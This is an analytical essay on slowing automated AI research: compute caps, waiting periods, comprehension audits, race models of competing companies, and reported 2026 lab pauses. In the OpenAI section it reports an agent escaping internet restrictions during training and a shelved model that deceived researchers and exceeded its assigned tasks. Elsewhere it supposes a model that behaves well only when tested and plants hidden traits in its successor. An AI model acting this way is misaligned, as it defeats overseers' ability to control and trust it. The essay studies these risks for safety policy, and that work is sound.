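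If a company now spends half its computing power on capabilities research, the cap would cut that share tenfold, to 5%. Under Greenblatt's rough formula, in which research speed is proportional to computing power raised to the 0.45, the company's research would slow to about 35% of its former pace. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would also help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, in which case research would slow to about half its former pace.

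None of this measures understanding. By the same formula, AI that made researchers 6.6 times as fast would cancel out the tenfold cut, while the people checking the work would be no faster. Canceling out the cut would be harder in practice, because AI doing research would itself use some of the scarce computing power. A limit set as a percentage also loosens as a company's total computing power grows. If the total rose twentyfold, 5% of it would equal everything the company has today.

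Computing power that companies can't use for research also remains available if the rule collapses. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 under Plan A. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so if the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast.

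Companies could get around the shares in several ways. For example, a company could have a customer generate training data with its model and then buy the data back, so that research would count as outside use. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customer data. It also expects regulators to have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research, since much work is both, so it would make companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay the full cost, while its competitors would get the benefit.

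Publication could also bring more human readers to the work. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo says companies should be open about everything except model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. But outsiders would face the same overwhelming amount of text as the company's own reviewers.

### A compulsory wait

The AI Futures Project also suggests making companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before they use it for AI research. Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January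 as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that he calls the 14 days an experiment and says the wait may grow longer.

The length matters a great deal. The table below assumes that a model takes 90 days to train and that developing each model requires using the one before it. The last column compares the newest model with the newest one a company may use for research, assuming the time horizon keeps doubling every four months.

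| Wait | Model generations per year | Newest model's time horizon, relative to the newest permitted one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | Same |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 1.1 times |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 1.4 times |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 1.7 times |
| Nine months | 1.0 | 4.8 times |

A real company would lose less speed than this, because it could start on the next model with help from older ones. A 14-day wait changes little while training takes three months. It would matter more if training became very short, because it would limit a company to 26 generations a year. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage of waiting periods in general. They slow progress most if AI research takes off quickly and have little effect if it doesn't, so people who doubt a fast takeoff have less reason to object.

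A waiting period gives people time to understand a model but doesn't require them to use that time to do so. In the earlier example, a company's agents make 500 changes a day and its staff can read 100. After 90 days of building a model this way, the company has 36,000 unread changes. Even if the agents then stopped, the staff could read only 1,400 of them, or about 4%, in 14 days, and about three-quarters in nine months.

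The wording leaves gaps too. Somebody has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier", and a company could release a series of small updates, none of which seems to advance it. The company could also declare training finished early to start the clock, then keep adjusting the model. According to Parekh, Anthropic's rule exempts safety and security work, but a lot of safety research also makes models more useful. The AI Futures Project would like similar exemptions but would drop them if companies found them too easy to exploit. Auditors would also have to judge from a model's activity whether it was doing AI research, and the group thinks they could learn to do this.

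### A model that never leaves the company

The most important case for a review limit to cover is a company that trains a model, never releases it, and runs 10,000 copies of it as researchers to build a successor.

The Beijing red line covers AI research done by AI systems, because it concerns self-improvement rather than release. But one manager's approval of the whole project might be enough to comply with it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably wouldn't apply, since AI research is not among the uses the Act lists as high-risk.

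Comprehension audits would cover the project from the start. Auditors could pick any part of the research, and a failed audit would stop internal use as well as release. A company might try to hide the project from its auditors, but Bodkin and colleagues reply that frontier research needs a lot of computing power, which companies already track closely. The harder problem is that the model might plant something in its successor's internals, which the audit doesn't require anyone to understand.

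A capability checkpoint works only if it applies inside the company, as it would under Amodei's November proposals. Constantin reports that companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Parekh adds that government or licensed testers could block internal training. But a test at the start of internal use covers only the model, not the research it goes on to do. If the model recognises the test and behaves well, its 10,000 copies can begin that research.

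Under the cap on computing power, those copies and their experiments would have to share 5% of the company's total. The copies would work more slowly, but nobody would have to read what they produced. The company could keep the new model to itself and meet the 70% requirement by serving customers an older one.

A company that had to wait nine months before using a model for research would have good reason to sell access to it in the meantime, because keeping it secret would be expensive. The AI Futures Project therefore expects that the public would often get models before the company used them for research, reversing the usual order. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of Plan A, supports a related recommendation to limit how far internal models may run ahead of public ones. A company that could afford to keep its model idle for nine months could still put all 10,000 copies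 to work afterwards. Anthropic's present rule requires a wait of only two weeks.

### Whether exact rules miss the danger

It may be impossible to draw a useful red line around automated AI research, which would be a problem for all of these rules. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many doubted that anyone could draw such a line. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk".

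The nine-month wait illustrates this researcher's point. A company could obey it and still set off an intelligence explosion if its nine-month-old models were good enough, while another might break it by using a new model only to tidy up old code.

One reply is that a vague rule can't stop anybody. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither has said what figure would make it slow down. A failed audit is at least a definite reason to stop, and an audit tests understanding directly. This is a good answer for a review limit, which is meant to keep people's understanding up with the work, but a weaker one for anyone whose main worry is the explosion, because people can understand a research project well and still be wrong about where it will lead.

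Chan and colleagues would use several measures at once, since each has different weaknesses. If a company let AI make more of its high-stakes decisions and also found more defects in AI-written work, the combination would be more worrying than either change alone. Using several measures makes a rule harder to game, but someone still has to set a limit for each.

The AI Futures Project would ideally regulate the risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's hazard rate, and the government would set a maximum. The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The group gives the example of three companies that each average about 1% per month. If the risks were independent, the total would reach about 40% after 17 months, since 0.99^51 is about 0.6. The group thinks the United States could hold the total to that level alone while staying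 ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. It admits that this risk is enormously high, and notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk limit can't stop matching the danger the way a nine-month wait can, but it depends on estimates that nobody can check. Companies would press assessors for low numbers, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project concedes both points. It argues that bribery is easier to expose under a computing cap, because a company has either kept to its share of computing or exceeded it.

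Combining a minimum wait with an audit could offset some of the weaknesses of each. A developer might keep a new model out of AI research for at least 60 days, and longer if the people who built it had not yet passed a comprehension audit. Competitors could check the 60-day wait fairly easily, but they would have to trust the audit result unless they had some say in choosing the auditors.

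## What happens to a company that slows down alone

A company could adopt any of these rules now, without waiting for its rivals. The competitive objection is that it would then fall behind them by enough to matter.

Going by METR's figures for Anthropic, a strict review limit would at worst slow a company to about half its current speed. The time horizon of frontier models doubles about every four months, so a rival at full speed gets three doublings a year and a company at half speed gets one and a half. After one year, the rival's models could handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the slower company's, and after two years eight times as long. If the rival were only 1.4 times as fast, its models could handle tasks 1.8 times as long after one year and 3.3 times as long after two.

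How much such a gap would hurt is harder to say.

### What a slower company could lose

Economists call the benefit of reaching a market early a first-mover advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several sources of it in AI. People who use a model supply prompts and corrections that help its developer improve it. A company with better models in-house can build the next ones faster. Customers find it hard to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits or they have built their software around it.

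A review limit would hurt the second of these advantages most, because it slows research that uses the company's own models. The other two are weaker reasons to fear slowing down. Choi and colleagues cite work suggesting that user data matters less when rivals can get similar data or when a model quickly learns all it can from the data. Switching costs also help a slower company keep its existing customers.

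Falling behind could also make it harder to raise money. Choi and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown tenfold a year for a decade, and a 2025 report that the valuations of leading private AI companies had doubled roughly every six months. Investors who pay such prices are betting that the company will stay near the frontier. If it doesn't, it may struggle to pay for its next model, and researchers who want to work with the best models can leave for a rival.

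These pressures get worse when progress comes from better software instead of more chips. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) describes two ways dependence on chips has restrained the race. Companies have to wait for new generations of chips, or for the money to buy them. They can also see roughly how many chips a rival has, so they can rule out that it is secretly racing ahead. If AI systems could find much better algorithms using the same chips, both restraints would disappear. A careful company would no longer know how far behind it was, and might assume the gap was large.

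Forethought considers it very dangerous for AI to triple the pace of software progress compared with 2020–23. It recommends that a company without strong protections pause once AI has doubled that pace. Anthropic may already have reached that point, since Cotra's reasoning implies that its algorithms are improving at least twice as fast as before.

### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of how competition erodes safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

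A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it expects to gain εse/μ. But its own AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε multiplied by its 1/n chance of winning. The gain and the cost are equal when

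s = μ/(en),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It also falls as μ gets smaller, because cutting corners then matters more compared with skill.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
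|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. But adding teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, since a weak team is then less likely to win. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. And when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own.

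A team with a lead can slow down somewhat without being overtaken. When everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Here e measures how much teams mind losing. The leader's safety level equals its lead when e is 1 and twice its lead when e is 0.5, because at the lower value the second team doesn't mind losing enough to take the risks needed to overtake.

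Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that alone commits to complete safety, but the outcome can be calculated from their model. Take two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows its own or the other's capability. Without such a commitment, both choose s = 0.5, each has a 25% chance of building a successful AI, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Now one team commits to s = 1. If the other team doesn't believe it and stays at 0.5, the careful team's chance of success falls to 12.5%, while the chance of disaster falls only to about 44%. If the other team does believe it, that team has less need to skimp on safety, and its best choice becomes s ≈ 0.82. The careful team then succeeds a third of the time, more often than before it committed. The other team succeeds about 54% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%.

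In this model, a company can gain by slowing down alone, provided its rival believes it will stay slow. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In its model, companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work, divide limited resources between speed and safety. The University of Chicago's school of public policy explains in its summary of the paper (UChicago Harris, 2026) that if one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

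Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting the same resources among more companies increases both total speed and the risk of disaster. If there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects building AGI to do itself more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

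In an example with invented numbers, a company would lose 100 in a disaster and gain 10 by winning the race. If its rivals race without it, the chance of disaster is 30%, so it expects to lose 30. If it joins them, the chance of disaster rises to 32%, but it has an even chance of winning if there is no disaster, so it expects to lose 28.6. Joining is slightly better for the company than staying out, although every company would be better off if nobody raced.

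Whether a company gains by joining the race depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If joining pushed the chance of disaster above a third, the company would do better to stay out. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that people who think racing is in their own interest underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. Their argument is mostly about powerful nations, but companies could make the same mistakes.

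In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also make the race safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety. A cap on computing power could therefore make the race less safe if there are few companies. Only a handful are at the frontier now, but nobody knows whether that is few enough for a cap to have this effect.

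### Letting someone else go first

Choi and colleagues give a commercial reason to delay a release. In their model, two companies each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it and perhaps release it later. If a product turns out to be unsafe, its maker pays damages and withdraws it. The products are similar, so a company that waits also learns from what happens to its rival's. But if the rival's product is safe, the rival keeps more than half of the market.

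Suppose the products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. There is a 20% chance that they are unsafe, the whole market is worth 1 in each period, and a disaster costs five times that, shared between the companies if both have released. If its rival releases now, a company that does the same expects

0.4 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.3,

which is its half of the profit in the first period, minus its share of the damages, plus its half of the profit in the second. A company that waits and follows only if the rival's product proves safe expects 0.8(1 − k), where k is the share of the market that the early company keeps. If k is 0.7, waiting is worth 0.24 and the company should release now. If k is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.32 and it should let its rival take the risk. The two options are equal at k = 0.625.

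Two competing companies can release their products too early or wait too long. If the first-mover advantage is strong, both may release too early, possibly only because each expects the other to. If the advantage is weaker and tests miss a lot, both may wait in the hope of learning from the other, even when releasing would have increased their combined profits. Choi and colleagues find that as the products become more likely to be unsafe, the mistake changes from releasing too early to waiting too long. If the products are likely enough to be unsafe, neither company releases early anyway.

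This helps a company that delays a release more than one that slows its research, because outsiders can see how a rival's public product behaves but learn very little from its internal research. The model also assumes that a company can stop the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it, which might not be possible with an AI that had escaped its developer's control.

### People and AI models in a laboratory race

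All these models assume that companies calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports what people did when paired up as competing companies. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, with 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

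A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, but a player who always chooses Safe against an opponent who never does gets 5.4. Choosing Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe is enough to win the whole prize, and even in the riskiest group it carries only a 10% chance of a setback.

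People played about as safely when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, with a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90%. People's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played. The group with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation. According to a figure caption, this group chose Unsafe less often, but the regressions and the discussion suggest that it chose Unsafe more often.

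The clearest pattern was that people copied each other. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The effect was smaller in the regression the researchers had planned in advance. Among people who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, and this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

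The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weak. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). That result was no longer significant when the analysis left out what players did in the first round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. That may be partly because choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead.

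The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show that competition made anyone less careful.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time. People differed from one another much more than copies of any one model did.

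The effect of falling behind was no more consistent here. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect the pattern reversed because Unsafe moves put a player in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference to its choices.

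Adding competitors did not steadily increase Unsafe play either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This is a poor test of the market models because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

It is also unclear how well the AI models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Some of the seven may well have done better, but their choices still depended heavily on the prompt. Changing the executive in the prompt from very cautious to very keen on risk raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points across the models tested.

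A laboratory game can test whether a supposed effect appears when people face simple incentives, but not how strong it would be in a company with a board, regulators and billions of dollars at stake. I would take the copying in the human experiment fairly seriously, since people have behaved similarly in many other repeated games, but I would give little weight to the effect of falling behind. If companies do copy each other, they might copy restraint as well as recklessness, which would put a company that slows down alone at less of a disadvantage.

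### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI slowed down alone several times in 2026. In July, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw new kinds of failure that its usual tests had missed.

A longer interruption followed in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, along with a significant number of other jobs involving Astra.

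IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that then, in September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, gives the dates of the pause as 20 September to 1 October.

Before that pause ended, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

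OpenAI says that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but the only figure it gives is for monitoring. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, or about a sixth of the combined total. If OpenAI monitored all its research this way on a fixed budget, Greenblatt's rough formula implies that the research would slow by about 8%. If all work stopped for two weeks, the setback would be equivalent to a gap of about 8% in time horizon. The actual setback from the August pause could be smaller, because other work continued, or larger, because the biggest run stayed on hold for longer.

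Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because customers already had a new model. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Customers did miss what OpenAI expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without help. By November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. I know of no figures on how many customers or how much revenue it lost in between.

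These cases show that a frontier company can stop important work for weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. They are weaker evidence that a company could keep to a standing review limit alone. OpenAI paused because something had gone wrong, and it started again once it had better safeguards. A review limit would slow it down every day, even when nothing seemed wrong, and the gap between it and its rivals would keep growing. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act, since customers don't want a model that deceives them and a company can be liable for what its agents do on the internet.

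One of OpenAI's new rules looks a little like a review limit, because it can make work wait until people understand it, but it applies only when an AI has flagged the work. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of a release test. Keeping the model from customers would not by itself stop OpenAI from using it in research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company releases. It applies to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around human oversight.

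### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can limit what it might lose by promising to be careful only if its rivals are too. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, said the company could adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

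The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Under it, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer was reaching dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

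Forethought proposes such an exception for a limit on speed itself. A company would work out how fast it could safely advance and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would make it fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor".

An exception like this makes it easier for a company to accept a limit, but it may also make rivals doubt that the company will keep to it. In the two-team example, the careful team gained only because its rival trusted it to stay careful. A rival that expects the company to use its exception has less reason to slow down. If two companies each have an exception and neither can see what the other is doing internally, each might also speed up because it wrongly believes the other is being reckless.

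If a company decides for itself whether a competitor is less cautious, it can drop the limit whenever a rival releases an impressive model. Forethought also wants a responsible outside body to approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. If that body had to approve each use of the exception, a company would need evidence about its rival's safeguards before it could speed up, and the rival would have more reason to believe that the company would keep to the limit.

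## When rivals would keep to a common pace

A company that promises to be careful only while its rivals are careful has to guess what they will do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask when rival companies would stop together without being forced to.

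The fourth premise of the competitive objection is that nobody can rely on rivals to accept a limit together. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by the same two economists, allows a closer test of this premise because the firms in its model choose how fast to go, not just whether to stop. In that model, the premise is true when the technology poses little danger to the firms themselves, but can be false when it poses a lot.

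### Two firms and a moving threshold

Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which it can change at any time. Its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot strike while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, disaster strikes at some hazard rate and permanently ends both firms' profits.

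Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(aA − bB).

Here a (α in the paper) measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and b (β in the paper) measures how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a is larger than b, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

The paper uses "safety threshold" to mean something like the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions. It doesn't discuss review limits, but the threshold could also stand for the most advanced AI work that people have checked and understood. On that reading, g is the speed of human review, and two firms that move exactly along the threshold are keeping to a common review limit.

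Suppose a = 2 and b = 1, so a firm that gains one unit of capability multiplies its profit by about 7.4 if its rival stands still and by 2.7 if its rival keeps up. Suppose also that g = 0.5, so people can check work half as fast as a racing firm can produce it. Firms discount future profits at a rate r = 3. One unit of time is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, so the numbers below are useful for comparing cases but don't translate into months. For simplicity, the hazard is a constant, λ, whenever the leading firm is above the threshold.

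If both firms start level on the threshold and pace along it forever, they face no risk and their profits grow at the rate g(a − b). Their future is then worth

1/(r − g(a − b)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400

times their current profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at the rate a − b, but the hazard acts like extra discounting. Racing is worth

1/(r − (a − b) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

| Hazard (λ) | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What can last |
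|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(a − b), which is 0.5 here. When the hazard is below it, racing is worth more than pacing, and either firm can do at least as well by racing alone as in a joint race. The firm racing alone would be in front, so the risk would be the same, and its rival would be no further ahead. So neither firm would keep to the common pace. A hazard of 0.3 means a 26% chance of disaster in each unit of time, yet the firms still can't sustain a permanent common pace. Fudenberg and Koh also rule out every other kind of restraint, but only for firms more impatient than these.

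The upper cutoff is (1 − g)a, which is 1 here. Above it, always racing is no longer a stable strategy for both firms, because a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down would do better to wait at the threshold for a while before racing again. Pacing is then the only one of the two strategies that is stable.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, equivalent to a hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 units of capability behind. If the leader races at once, its future is worth 0.345 times its current profit. If it stays at the threshold until the rival draws level, and the rival then races on, the leader gets 0.340. If the rival instead joins it in pacing, the paper's formulas give the leader 0.370. The leader has little to lose by waiting, and should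 wait if it sees at least a 17% chance that the rival will join in. But waiting means giving up its whole lead, which might be harder for a real company than it is in this example.

So the fourth premise isn't generally true. Two firms that care only about profit can keep to a common pace without a regulator or contract, as long as a disaster would cost them enough. Each keeps to the pace while the other does, because departing would lead the other to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh note that a common pace would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm a disaster does to everyone else.

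### When AI speeds up and review doesn't

Both cutoffs contain the factor 1 − g, so they rise as review gets slower relative to AI. If people could check work 90% as fast as a racing firm produced it, the cutoffs would be 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms could pace even at a hazard of 0.3. If people could check it only 10% as fast, the cutoffs would be 0.9 and 1.8, and the firms could no longer pace at a hazard of 0.6. A firm that waits for slower reviewers gives up more growth, so the danger must be greater for the wait to be worthwhile.

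Fudenberg and Koh fix the top speed at 1, but AI that automates research raises the top speed itself. If the top speed becomes m and review stays at g, the same reasoning gives cutoffs of (m − g)(a − b) and (m − g)a. With m = 2 and g still 0.5, the cutoffs are 1.5 and 3. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms could have paced before, but now they can only race. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic suggests a change of this size is realistic.

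Going faster might also be more dangerous. If the hazard doubled from 0.9 to 1.8 along with the top speed, the firms could still either keep to a common review limit or exceed it. The limit therefore becomes harder to sustain as AI speeds up, unless the danger to the firms grows enough to offset this.

Even review that was 99% as fast as AI would leave some firms racing. Suppose the hazard equals k times the distance between the leading firm and the threshold, rather than being constant. As g approaches 1, the cutoffs for k in this example approach 2 and 4 instead of falling to zero, because a racing firm then pulls ahead of its reviewers so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

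Whether firms would gain by slowing down also depends on the size of the backlog. Above the threshold, they would have to pause until people caught up, losing growth while the danger continued. At a hazard of 0.6, two evenly matched firms would gain by pausing only if people could catch up within about 0.04 units of time. That limit rises to about 0.12 at a hazard of 0.9 and 0.34 at 5, but it is only 0.23 at 20, because firms that expect a disaster before the pause ends have little reason to pause. Companies that want a review limit would therefore do better to adopt it before much unread work has piled up.

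### How soon a rival must find out

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In reality, a company can defect in secret, and its rivals find out only after a delay, called the detection lag. Fudenberg and Koh represent this lag by assuming that each new model stays internal for a time L before it becomes public, and that only public models earn profit or cause danger.

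A defector then races for L units of time while its rival still paces. After that the rival notices, and both race forever. In the example, the value of defecting is

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(1.5+λ)s) ds + e^(0.5L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(2+λ)s) ds.

The first integral covers the time before the rival finds out, when the defector's profits grow especially fast. The second covers the race that follows. The factor in front of it reflects the lead of 0.5L that the defector has built up by then and never loses. A common pace can last as long as B(L) is no more than 0.400, the value of pacing. Solving B(L) = 0.4 gives the longest lag that the firms can tolerate:

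L = ln[1.25/((1 − λ)(2 + λ))]/(1.5 + λ).

| Hazard (λ) | Longest tolerable lag | Extra profit from the lead built up by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 36% |

At a hazard of 0.5, the firms keep to a common pace only if each would notice immediately when the other raced past the threshold. At 1 or more, they keep to it however long noticing would take, because a firm would lose by racing past the threshold even if its rival never noticed.

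Patience helps. At a hazard of 0.9, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 lengthens the tolerable lag from 0.61 to 0.98.

Faster AI shortens the inspection lag that firms can tolerate. If the top speed rises by 20% while the speed of review stays the same, the tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.9 falls from 0.61 to 0.13. If the top speed rises by 40%, the tolerable lag falls to zero. If the top speed and the hazard both rise by 40%, it falls to about 0.19, less than a third of its original value. Inspections that were quick enough when companies agreed on them could therefore become too slow within a few model generations.

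*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a related problem when two countries pause AI progress but keep adding computing power. A country that cheats late can advance faster than one that cheats early. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader if it cheated at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years later. After about month 19, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

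Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an embedded evaluator, an outside examiner with lasting, employee-like access. They name METR as an example. This would shorten or remove the lag if the examiner could see everything that mattered.

Their set-up fits AI research poorly in one respect, because an internal model that is building its own successor could cause a disaster before any customer uses it. A defector would then run the risk before it earned anything, which makes defection less attractive than in their set-up. But the internal model would also speed up the defector's research, so the lead it built in secret could be larger than 0.5L.

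### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* models a starker choice. Each of the two firms advances at full speed until it stops, and then it can't start again. Disaster can strike only while at least one firm is still advancing, so once both have stopped, their profits are safe.

A firm whose rival has already stopped compares two rates: how fast its own progress raises its profit, in proportion to what it earns now, and the hazard. It stops when the hazard is at least as high. With the same kind of profits as before, this means it stops when

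λ ≥ a.

If firms can see each other stop, they won't go beyond this point together either. Each knows that if it stops there, its rival will notice, find itself alone and stop too.

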